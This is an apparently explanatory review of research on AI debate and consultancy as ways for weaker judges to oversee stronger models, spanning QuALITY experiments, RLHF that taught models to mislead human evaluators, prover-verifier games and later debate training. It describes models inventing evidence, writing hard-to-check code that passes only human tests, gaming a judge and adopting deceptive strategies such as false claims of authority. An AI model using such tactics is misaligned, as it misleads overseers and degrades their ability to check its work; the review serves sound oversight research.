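At best-of-16, the gap in win rate was eight percentage points. The gap in log-odds depends on how often the judge believed consultants overall.

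| Correct consultants believed | Incorrect consultants believed | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 1.0 |
| 98% | 90% | 1.7 |
| 99.5% | 91.5% | 2.9 |

Correct consultants would have needed to convince the judge 99.5% of the time to keep the log-odds gap from the replication. That is possible but demanding, so the gap probably shrank on both scales. But the estimate is fragile. The starting gap would have been 2.2 if correct consultants had won 38 of 40 times in the replication instead of 39. The two experiments also used different questions.

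Fleming's results also show that debate could beat consultancy without best-of-N selection. They are weak evidence of how selection affects accuracy in debate, because a result from 40 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. His 82.5% is higher than the 75.6% that Khan and colleagues obtained with best-of-16, which would suggest that selection lowers accuracy, but the difference is within that margin.

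### Why the two protocols diverge

Khan and colleagues attribute the consultancy result to the models' earlier RLHF training, which had already made them good at defending correct answers and bad at defending incorrect ones. Sampling many arguments lets a model find deceptive approaches that it would rarely try first, so the incorrect side has more to gain from sampling.

The explanation based on honest habits is plausible, but it predicts that selection should help the incorrect side in debate too. In debate, the correct side's advantage grew instead. Honest habits can't explain both trends unless having an opponent changes the outcome.

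A ceiling effect explains the consultancy result more simply. If the judge already believes nearly every correct consultant, selection can add at most a few points to that side's win rate, whereas incorrect consultants still lose a third of their cases and have more room to improve. The gap in win rate would shrink even if selection improved both sides' arguments equally. Khan pointed out in a forum comment that the two sides' chances of winning must add up to one in debate, but those of a correct and an incorrect consultant need not. Equal improvements would therefore leave win rates in debate unchanged, while both consultants' win rates could rise.

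Equal gains for both sides could even explain the rising accuracy in debate, as in the worked model of best-of-N. On this explanation, selection makes debates more reliable by removing occasional weak arguments for the correct answer, without increasing that side's average lead in argument strength. This still helps a supervisor, but only until both sides argue consistently well. After that, accuracy can rise further only if the side arguing for the correct answer improves more than the other.

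The three explanations are compatible, and the experiment can't separate them. The uncertainty about honest habits matters most, because a model that lies willingly might gain more from selection in debate as well. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would suit deceptive models. Khan reported that they had tried GPT-4 without RLHF as a debater, but it had too much trouble following the instructions. They wanted a model trained to be helpful but not honest, but no developer offered access to one. Fleming had planned to use a version of Meta's Llama without such training but gave up because of technical problems.

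### People as judges

For the human study, the researchers recruited 30 people, trained them on easier questions and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with the other judges and how clearly they explained their verdicts. The researchers did not consider whether the verdicts were right, because a supervisor of more capable systems could not check this. The judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. All the debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection.

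| Judge accuracy | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Naive judge | 60% | 48% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear when the transcripts were fixed in advance (p = 0.001) and only just significant when judges could ask questions (p = 0.048). Human accuracy in naive judging comes from a separate set of 24 questions, because nobody could judge the same story twice, so the difference between 60% and 88% is approximate.

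Human judges resisted the consultants far better than GPT-4-Turbo did, possibly because the arguments had been selected to match GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, which people only partly share. This difference is a reason for caution about using models in place of human judges, at least in consultancy.

The study gives weaker evidence that accuracy rises with debaters' ratings than that debate works better than consultancy. In another experiment, people judged debates by two lower-rated debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, and were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo. But both were also weaker models, which may explain the difference. Accuracy was about the same for the two, although model judges had rated them 139 points apart, so people and models apparently disagree about what is persuasive.

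Before the main study, the researchers ran several smaller ones with GPT-4 models, using various prompts and selection ranging from none to best-of-4. Across all the studies, including the main one, accuracy in debates with fixed transcripts was between 86% and 92%. People therefore did well even without selection, and there is no obvious sign that best-of-16 made them more accurate. The sets of questions differed, so a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

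Human judges were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, and if anything too cautious. In debates with fixed transcripts, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues had been overconfident when nearly certain, but the 2024 judges could not state more than 95% confidence, which ruled out the most extreme mistakes.

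GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, was overconfident in every protocol. When the researchers swapped the positions of the two answers, it sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining over 98% confident. A training reward based on the judge's log-odds would magnify this overconfidence.

Combining several verdicts helped more in debate than in consultancy. With human judges, a vote weighted by confidence raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different debate about the same question, so the vote may have corrected debaters' mistakes as well as judges'. With GPT-4-Turbo, taking the majority of several verdicts on the same transcript raised accuracy by four percentage points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Repeated judging removes random errors, so the fact that it didn't help in consultancy suggests that the consultants had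 misled GPT-4-Turbo consistently.

The researchers read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong human verdicts. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had used its evidence badly, usually by overlooking a quotation that would have settled the question. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the incorrect answer. Michael and colleagues had found the same two leading causes with human debaters.

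Even the best of 16 arguments often left out the decisive line from the story. Selection can't add a quotation that none of the candidates contains, and a scoring model without access to the story can't detect the omission. Khan and colleagues therefore think that better debaters would raise accuracy further. The correct side clearly has room to improve, but the list of errors doesn't show how much room the incorrect side has.

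### Quotations, rounds and questions

The results depend almost entirely on the verified quotations. In one test, the researchers compared GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge when debaters could give only quotations, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was lower with only arguments than with both, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily, and much higher with only quotations. The same was true in consultancy.

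The arguments helped the wrong side. This agrees with Parrish and colleagues' 2022 results but doesn't fit well with the 2018 proposal, in which the exchange of arguments is supposed to expose the lie. Much of the benefit in this task may come from letting two opponents choose the evidence. This is consistent with a survey of the human judges, in which 81% of the 16 respondents said they mostly relied on quotations.

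Arguments help when a genuine quotation is misleading. In one debate, the question was what a girl called Teena does with her friend Eddie. The wrong answer was that he teaches her about isotopes on a hike, and the debater defending it quoted a long explanation of isotopes that Eddie does give in the story. The opposing debater replied that Eddie gives it at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. The software had confirmed that the first quotation matched the text, but only the rebuttal showed the judge when Eddie said it.

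The researchers also had to instruct the model judge to take verification into account, because under their first instructions it gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. They tested the new instructions by relabelling one side's genuine quotations as unverified. With the new instructions, accuracy fell when they relabelled the correct side's quotations and rose when they relabelled the incorrect side's. GPT-4-Turbo also gave higher ratings to longer arguments when the researchers asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, so they imposed the word limit.

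Without these corrections, selection would probably have favoured long arguments and invented quotations, which make a debater more persuasive without helping the judge find the truth. Selection instead favoured arguments with more verified quotations. The main trend therefore comes from optimising against a judge whose most obvious weaknesses the researchers had already found and fixed. Stronger optimisation would search for the remaining weaknesses.

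More rounds of debate did not make model judges more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high for up to six rounds but was best after one or two, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell markedly after the second. Neither debater has seen the other's argument in the first round, so a judge who does best at that point gains nothing from rebuttal. Khan and colleagues infer that the incorrect debater becomes more persuasive to model judges as a debate continues, and again attribute this to the correct debater's failure to find the best quotations. Yet their scoring model favoured the correct side more in later rounds. Because that measurement used the dummy reply, it may not capture how much the real opponent weakens the correct side's case.

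In consultancy, more rounds raised accuracy. Both correct and incorrect consultants became less convincing as the conversation went on, perhaps because a judge who keeps asking questions becomes less inclined to agree.

Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, and letting a model ask the questions made it slightly worse. This surprised the researchers, because questions let the judge direct the debaters to whatever remains unclear. But a judge who has not read the story may not know what to ask, and each debater already has an incentive to point out weaknesses in the other's case.

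### Failures on other tasks and the dispute over the abstract

Before settling on stories hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten standard benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. The judge could see everything the debaters saw, and it did worse with a debate than when answering alone on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, the debaters did not know enough to argue well. Claude 2 also did no better when it judged debates between stronger GPT-4 debaters.

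The paper describes these failures in an appendix. In the forum discussion of the paper, one researcher objected that its abstract overclaimed by saying that debate "consistently helps" non-experts. The result held for one reading test, in which the debaters knew more than the judge but were no more intelligent. Future supervisors may face systems that reason better than they do, and the obvious way to test that case is to compare how well a weaker judge answers physics questions with debate and alone. Given the failures elsewhere, the critic thought the paper had shown only that debate works in one setting.

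The authors agreed to qualify the abstract, which now names the reading test and adds that the non-experts are otherwise as capable as the experts. They kept the title, although another commenter wanted it in the past tense so that it would report what happened in these experiments. That commenter worried that people working on AI policy would read the title as an established general rule about persuasion.

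Dan Valentine, one of the authors, defended the hidden-text task in his reply. He did not regard the failed attempts as strong evidence against debate, since they had taken only a few weeks and involved no training. He argued that a transcript mainly adds noise when the judge can already answer most questions, and that when the judge can't, debaters with the same ability as the judge can't argue the case properly either. But he acknowledged that nobody had tested the main trend on any other data. He also said it would count against debate if a GPT-4 judge gained nothing from debates between GPT-5 models on tasks where GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.

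Commenters also disagreed about how closely best-of-N selection approximates training. One had expected "more persuasive" to mean that the debaters were trained directly against the judge, and thought the result generalised much less because they weren't. Khan replied that best-of-N is a very good approximation of reinforcement learning. Another person replied that it is a reasonable approximation of moderate training, but that real training could apply far more pressure.

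Valentine and his colleagues gave GPT-4 the human debates and consultancies from Michael and colleagues' study. It judged the debates more accurately than the consultancies and agreed with the human judges more often on them. But those debaters had been writing for people. Valentine expected that they would have tried strange adversarial strategies if they had known their judge was a language model, and he would not have been surprised if persuasiveness had then stopped being linked to accuracy. He would not have blamed debate itself for this, because he thought language models of the time were much easier to attack in this way than people.

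## Training models to convince a judge, 2024 to 2025

Training can make a rare trick common, which selection among N samples cannot do. Suppose a model uses a trick in one of every 10,000 arguments. With best-of-16 selection, the trick will appear among the samples for about one question in 600, however well it works. In a training run that samples 50,000 arguments, it will appear about five times, and each time it convinces the judge, training makes it more common in later samples. If its frequency doubled with each round of training, the model would use it in about four-fifths of its arguments after 13 rounds. Training can also combine tricks. Two independent tricks this rare would occur together once in 100 million arguments, but if the model already used the first in nearly every argument, they would occur together about once in 10,000.

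Good habits, such as quoting the decisive passage, can spread in the same way. Which habits spread depends on what convinces the judge.

### Training without an opponent

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with ordinary RLHF and measured how well people could judge the results. One task used QuALITY questions with two possible answers. A 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 chose an answer and wrote an argument for it, which made this a form of open consultancy. The researchers first trained the model to imitate the human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for high scores from a reward model. They tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts in Khan and colleagues' study and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website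 where users compare the answers of two models.

The other task was programming, for which the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder. In a pilot, people had mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem.

For the evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could search the story. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Nobody told them whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

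| Before and after RLHF | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in acceptance of all outputs | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

The models became hardly any more accurate. If we assume their accuracy did not change at all, we can use the table to work out how much of the extra acceptance came from wrong outputs. People make a mistake when they accept a wrong output or reject a correct one, so the rise in acceptance plus the rise in mistakes equals twice the rise in wrong outputs accepted. In programming, wrong programs account for practically all of the 14.3-point rise in acceptance. Wrong answers account for about 8.4 of the 9.4 points with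 the general reward. With the task-specific reward they account for 10.8 points, which is more than the whole increase, so people must have accepted fewer correct answers than before.

A ceiling effect can't explain this result, though it may explain why selection made Khan and colleagues' consultants harder to judge. Before training with the task-specific reward, people misjudged 42.9% of outputs but accepted only about 41% of the wrong ones, so they must have rejected over 40% of the correct ones. That left plenty of room for improvement, but after training they misjudged more than half of the outputs.

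The evaluators worked at least as hard after RLHF as before. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students had to rely more on tests. For one problem, its program passed all the tests that people wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Its program for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but people could easily find the mistake because the code was clearer.

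When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct outputs, accuracy improved and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. The damage therefore came from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The question-answering results are harder to interpret because the paper is unclear about how much of the story the model could use. It lists the training input as the question and the two answers, without the story, but also describes the model as picking out misleading fragments of the story. If the model couldn't read the story, it had little way to improve except by becoming more persuasive. This doesn't affect the programming results, because the model had the whole problem.

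### Retraining the judge

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI worked with school mathematics problems and retrained the judge as models learned to fool it. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

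In the prover-verifier game, a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a much smaller one (the verifier) scores how likely each is to be correct. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train a verifier to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and those of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning in two roles. The "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convince it.
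3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start both models again from their original weights.

Kirchner and colleagues compare the game to consultancy because the verifier sees one solution at a time. But unlike the judge in most consultancy experiments, the verifier learns from an answer key.

In every round the researchers plotted, the sneaky prover eventually wrote incorrect solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones, though this took more training in later rounds. To check whether the verifier had become harder to fool, they trained separate provers to attack it, using three different rewards. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood 8,000 steps of every attack after its first round, but one with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks for several rounds.

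One of these rewards was the verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution was correct. This is close to ordinary RLHF. The prover's accuracy fell below 20% after enough training against a verifier that was not yet robust. An experiment that stopped earlier might have found only that convincing solutions were more often correct.

When the reward prioritised the correctness or incorrectness of the answer over how convincing the solution was, the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the lying prover's style without learning to find the error.

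People became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid the loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

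The sneaky prover also became harder for people to catch. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single mistake in turning a word problem into an equation. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study was a pilot with design flaws. If the result holds, training made honest solutions easier to confirm and dishonest ones harder to reject. The paper plots people's accuracy without listing the values, so it is hard to tell which change was larger.

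### Training debaters against each other

Neither of the previous experiments gave the judge an opposing argument. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a debater against copies of itself and compared it with a model trained as a consultant. They used hard QuALITY questions and hid the story from the judge. The two debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, then each wrote a second speech after reading the other's opening.

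The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Before fine-tuning, it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. The researchers fine-tuned it on people's verdicts and stated confidence, including their mistakes, from the earlier studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. Unlike Anthropic's 2023 judge, it therefore did not need an answer key. They then kept the judge fixed while they trained the debater.

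The debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The researchers first trained it to imitate speeches from human debaters and from GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 selection. They then used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative to the usual reinforcement learning. Ordinary DPO takes a preferred and a rejected output for the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one, without accounting for how strong the preference is.

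Arnesen and colleagues used the judge's confidence to set a target for how strongly the model should prefer one speech to another:

P(speech 1 preferred) = σ(γ × (C₁ − C₂)).

Here C₁ and C₂ are the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer at the end of debates containing each speech. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability, and γ, which was 7 for debate, sets how strongly a difference in confidence affects the target. If the judge's confidence is 80% with one speech and 60% with the other, the target is σ(1.4), or about 80%. With the researchers' settings, the model meets this target once training has multiplied the ratio between the two speeches' probabilities by about 16. In ordinary DPO, the target would be 100%, even if the judge's confidence differed by only one percentage point.

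To score the speeches, the researchers had one debater write two openings for each debate, then two alternative second speeches to follow each opening. The judge read all four versions of the debate, and each opening's score was the judge's average confidence across the two versions that contained it. An opening that sounds good but doesn't hold up against the opponent's reply therefore gets a low score. Khan and colleagues' dummy reply could not ensure this.

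A debater rewarded with the judge's log-odds won only 42% of debates against the debater rewarded with the judge's probability. The larger rewards that log-odds give for making a nearly certain judge more certain therefore did not help.

After training, the debater won 82.5% of debates against the model it had started from. That is a lead of about 270 Elo points, compared with 80 to 210 for best-of-16 selection in Khan and colleagues' tournament. The comparison is rough because the judges differed, but training optimised the debater at least as much as selection had.

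Judge accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), and the trend appeared on both easier and harder questions. All versions of the debater came from one model, so differences in capability can't explain the trend.

The increase in accuracy is small compared with the gain in persuasiveness, so training improved arguments for the incorrect answer almost as much as arguments for the correct one. Accuracy averaged 77% during training. If it rose from 75% to 79%, for example, the correct side's advantage grew from about 190 to 230 Elo points. A model that gained 270 points overall would then have gained about 290 when arguing for the correct answer and 250 when arguing for the incorrect one.

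The training run was also short. The researchers ran two rounds of DPO on 1,252 questions, restarting from the imitation model each time. Arnesen and colleagues accept that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments, which are unlikely to arise from questions about a short story.

### What the consultant learned

Training also made the consultant more persuasive. The judge accepted its answer about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not clearly change. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, the consultancy formula implies that the judge's acceptance rate rose by 14 percentage points both when the consultant was correct (from about 54% to 68%) and when it was incorrect (from 18% to 32%).

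Selection had lowered the judge's accuracy in Khan and colleagues' consultancies, but that judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. The fine-tuned judge was more sceptical, and its accuracy did not fall. This fits the ceiling-effect explanation, although the two experiments also used different models and optimisation methods.

After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than its starting model's. The consultant became more convincing while giving the judge less evidence. Its speeches contained 70% fewer quoted words than its starting model's, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

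Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the speeches without fine-tuning it. The correlation between win rates under GPT-4o and under the training judge was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Much of what the consultant had learned was apparently specific to the training judge, as one would expect from judge hacking. The debater's skills carried over much better, though both judges were OpenAI models and people might react differently.

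### Two fairer baselines

Some of debate's advantage over consultancy might come from having two cases to compare, even if neither side answers the other. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with two further baselines, both using the trained consultant.

In **ensembled consultancy**, the judge hears one consultant argue for answer A and, separately, another argue for answer B. The researchers then average the two judgements. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 90% after hearing the case for A and 30% after hearing the case for B. Either consultant alone would have convinced the judge, but the average favours A at 60%. Averaging cancels out a general tendency to agree with consultants.

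In **double consultancy**, the judge reads both cases together and gives one verdict. This lets the judge compare specific pieces of evidence. The consultants still can't read each other's speeches, so neither can reply to the other.

| Judge accuracy | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
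| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Easier questions are the 66% on which the debater, before DPO, chose to defend the correct answer when given the choice. The figures cover models from throughout training.

Judges were nine percentage points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy. Hearing both sides separately accounts for four of those points, reading the two cases together accounts for another three, and everything specific to debate accounts for the remaining two. Debate's lead over double consultancy was 3.7 points on the harder questions and close to zero on the easier ones. These averages may understate debate's advantage after training, because accuracy rose with training in debate but not clearly in double consultancy.

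Rebuttal doesn't seem to explain even the last two points. When Arnesen and colleagues trained another model for debates with only an opening speech, judges were just as accurate. The debaters may not have produced real rebuttals, or the judge may not have used them. In one published debate about why a family is travelling through space, each side accuses the other of misreading a quotation. One debater then cites a grandfather's complaint about the family's vehicle as evidence that they are travelling for money.

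The one-speech debates suggest another explanation, which is that training with an opponent discourages unsupported claims. Such a claim may convince a judge who hears nothing else, but it looks weak beside an opponent's quotation. One-speech debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge, since both present two independent cases side by side. The models differ only in whether they trained with an opposing case in front of the judge. Early in training, judges were equally accurate with both. In the second half, they were more accurate with the models trained for debate, although the difference from the last consultant was not statistically significant.

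The opponent therefore helped mainly by giving the judge something to compare, and perhaps by stopping training from rewarding certain tricks. The 2018 proposal relied instead on the opponent to expose a particular lie. Comparing the two cases only helps the judge if the evidence for the true one is visibly stronger, which is likely when a story contains a decisive quotation. If a false case looks equally good until someone points out its flaw, debate would still need rebuttals that expose the flaw.

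### Evolving strategies for persuasion or for truth

Training usually changes a model's weights, but Reedi and colleagues (2025) optimised only the debaters' prompts. In one version, they evolved prompts to win debates. In the other, they paired prompts into teams. The debaters using the two prompts still argued for opposing answers, but the team's rating depended on how often the judge chose the correct one. The researchers wanted to know which objective produced strategies that worked as well on new questions as on those used for selection.

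The experiments used the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and between 3 and 100 training questions. The same model debated, judged and wrote new prompts. The table gives judge accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on the test questions, in percentage points. A positive number means the strategies did worse on new questions.

| Training questions | Objective | 7B | 32B | 72B |
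|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Persuasion | −2.3 | 1.5 | −7.1 |
| 3 | Truth | 11.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | Persuasion | −2.8 | −1.9 | −2.3 |
| 5 | Truth | 4.7 | 0.0 | −6.0 |
| 10 | Persuasion | −1.1 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| 10 | Truth | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | Persuasion | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 100 | Truth | 0.2 | −1.9 | 2.8 |

The number was lower for persuasion in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The largest difference, 13.9 points, came from the smallest model, trained on three questions. With 100 questions, persuasion was ahead by 0.6 and 3.2 points for two models and behind by 1.6 for the third.

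Reedi and colleagues conclude that competition to persuade produces reasoning that transfers better. A simpler explanation is that only the truth objective uses the answers to the training questions, so only it can overfit to them by favouring prompts that happen to give the right verdicts. This risk is greater when there are only three questions. A small difference between training and test accuracy doesn't show good reasoning either, since a judge who guessed at random would show no difference on average.

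Accuracy on new questions is the more useful result, and the persuasion strategies often matched or beat the truth strategies on it. This is encouraging for supervisors who have no answer key. But some conditions used very few questions, and the confidence intervals reflect variation among the 15 best strategies or teams, not among the questions. The two versions also used different instructions for writing new prompts, so they differed in more than their objective.

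Reedi and colleagues also compared evolution with generating an equal number of prompts from a few examples, without feedback from debates. The evolved prompts averaged 544 Elo points and the others 412, leaving out the family that the researchers deliberately kept unskilled. A gap of 132 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 68%. Best-of-N would keep only the strongest candidate, so this comparison of averages does not establish the advantage over best-of-N that they claim.

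Some of the evolved prompts would not help a judge. In the deception family, one of the starting prompts told the debater to exaggerate its qualifications. By later generations, this had become long instructions to pose as the leading authority on the topic and to claim that experts overwhelmingly agreed. The judge can't check such claims, and a debater can make them equally well for either answer.

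## Judges who can check part of the work, 2024 to 2026

In the experiments on hidden stories, debaters could help the judge simply by quoting the text. When the judge sees everything the debaters see, the debaters can only point out a step the judge has missed or explain one the judge could not work out. In one school mathematics question, for example, Joy reads 8 pages of a book in 20 minutes, and the judge has to choose between two short computer programs meant to calculate how many hours she will need for 120 pages. Only one program gives the right answer, five hours.

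The judge can also ignore the debaters and work through both programs alone, so debate has to beat direct answering, in which the judge hears no arguments. Khan and colleagues found that debate usually made GPT-4 less accurate on questions like this, but GPT-4 was both the judge and the debaters. A more relevant test uses a judge weaker than the debaters.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test in 2024 with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. The three hidden-text tasks used QuALITY, a separate set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of the graduate-level science test GPQA in which the debaters could quote an expert's explanation of the answer. The judge saw everything in five other tasks, which covered mathematics, formal logic, general knowledge, popular misconceptions and GPQA without the explanation. The ninth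 task used college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played all the debaters and consultants. It wrote four candidates for each turn and chose the one it rated most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy without any arguments.

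| Judge | Hidden text | Judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Debate and direct answering did not differ significantly on the image questions (p = 0.11), which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge. Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. On hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it read the article directly.

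Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters and so had little to learn from them. Of the two remaining judges, one showed a small benefit from debate and the other gave an unclear result. The small benefit is not strong evidence, because four comparisons have about a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if debate makes no difference.

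The researchers suspect that the judges' training favours direct answering, since developers usually train and test models on plain questions and rarely on debates. Training a judge on debates might help, as it did at Anthropic in 2023.

### When the judge misses the point

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In the experiments with hidden stories, the most common cause of mistakes in debate had been that the honest debater left out the decisive evidence. In 11 of the 12 debates about formal logic, by contrast, the judge made a logical error, although the honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. A more skilled honest debater would therefore not have helped much.

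The other 12 debates were about popular misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that suited its answer. In two, the dishonest debater drew an inattentive judge towards an incomplete part of the question. Both tactics might become more common if training rewarded debaters for winning.

To see whether more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, the researchers rated five debaters from their opening arguments alone. Four were different models, and the fifth was Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 selection. Accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings on hidden-text tasks, but when the judge saw everything, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less. All five debaters had higher ratings when arguing for the correct answer. This advantage grew slightly with overall rating on hidden-text tasks and showed no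 clear trend on the others. Khan and colleagues' finding that the truth's advantage grows with persuasiveness therefore may not extend much beyond QuALITY. (The two sets of ratings are on different scales. Kenton and colleagues divide rating differences by 500 instead of 400, so a 100-point lead predicts a win rate of 61%, not 64%.)

Judges were about as accurate when debaters submitted their first draft as when debaters chose from four drafts, which Kenton and colleagues call a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. But the selection was weak, since the debater model chose from just four drafts without input from the judge. The experiment therefore hardly tests what happens when arguments fit the judge's particular weaknesses.

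### Roger's objection to forced lying

In his 2024 post *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger argued that the usual form of consultancy, in which an adviser is told to defend a random side, is too easy to beat. Someone who wanted an answer would let the adviser choose its side and train it to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is easier to defend, the adviser will learn to defend the truth, even if it would prefer to mislead.

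Roger also described cases where this would beat debate. Suppose a judge gives arguments for the correct answer an average score of 6.0 and arguments for the incorrect one 5.9, and both sets of scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2. These figures are invented, but they fit his assumptions. In a single debate, the correct side would score higher only about 51% of the time. Training an adviser would average out this randomness. An adviser that had learned the two averages but couldn't predict the random part would argue for the correct answer every time, because that scores slightly higher on average.

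A researcher who worked on the original consultancy experiments replied that this advantage isn't specific to consultancy. A model trained through debate would also learn which answer tends to win, and it could give that answer without a debate. Roger agreed. The researcher also explained that the even split was meant to make the experiment easier to interpret, not to be recommended for practical use. If a judge can simply defer to a reliable consultant, it is hard to see what either protocol contributes. Roger accepted ordinary consultancy as a way to debug debate, but thought that anyone asking how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the strongest alternative.

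### When the adviser chooses the wrong answer

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy by reusing the existing consultancy transcripts in which Gemini Pro 1.5 happened to argue for the answer it would have chosen on its own. For open debate, they reused the debate transcripts and labelled the debater arguing for that answer the protagonist. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of questions where the judge saw everything, and 71% of image questions.

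In open consultancy, the judges followed the consultant about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, they followed the protagonist less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong.

To see what this means for training, let a be the share of questions on which the adviser is right, c the share of correct advisers that the judge follows and i the share of incorrect ones. Then

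judge accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − i).

If c and i are equal, the judge's verdict carries no information about whether the adviser is right, and the judge can do no better than always agreeing. Kenton and colleagues plot their rates without listing them, so the example below uses invented rates for an adviser that is right on 84 of 100 questions.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
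| Judge follows a correct adviser | 90% | 80% |
| Judge follows an incorrect adviser | 90% | 50% |
| Judge accuracy | 77% | 75% |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 16 | 14.4 | 8 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 84% | 89% |

Open consultancy is more accurate than open debate in this example, but its verdicts are useless as a training reward. The answers the judge accepts are correct 84% of the time, the same rate as the adviser's answers before judging. Rewarding open debate's verdicts would still favour correct answers to some extent. In the actual results, open consultancy was more accurate than open debate on hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

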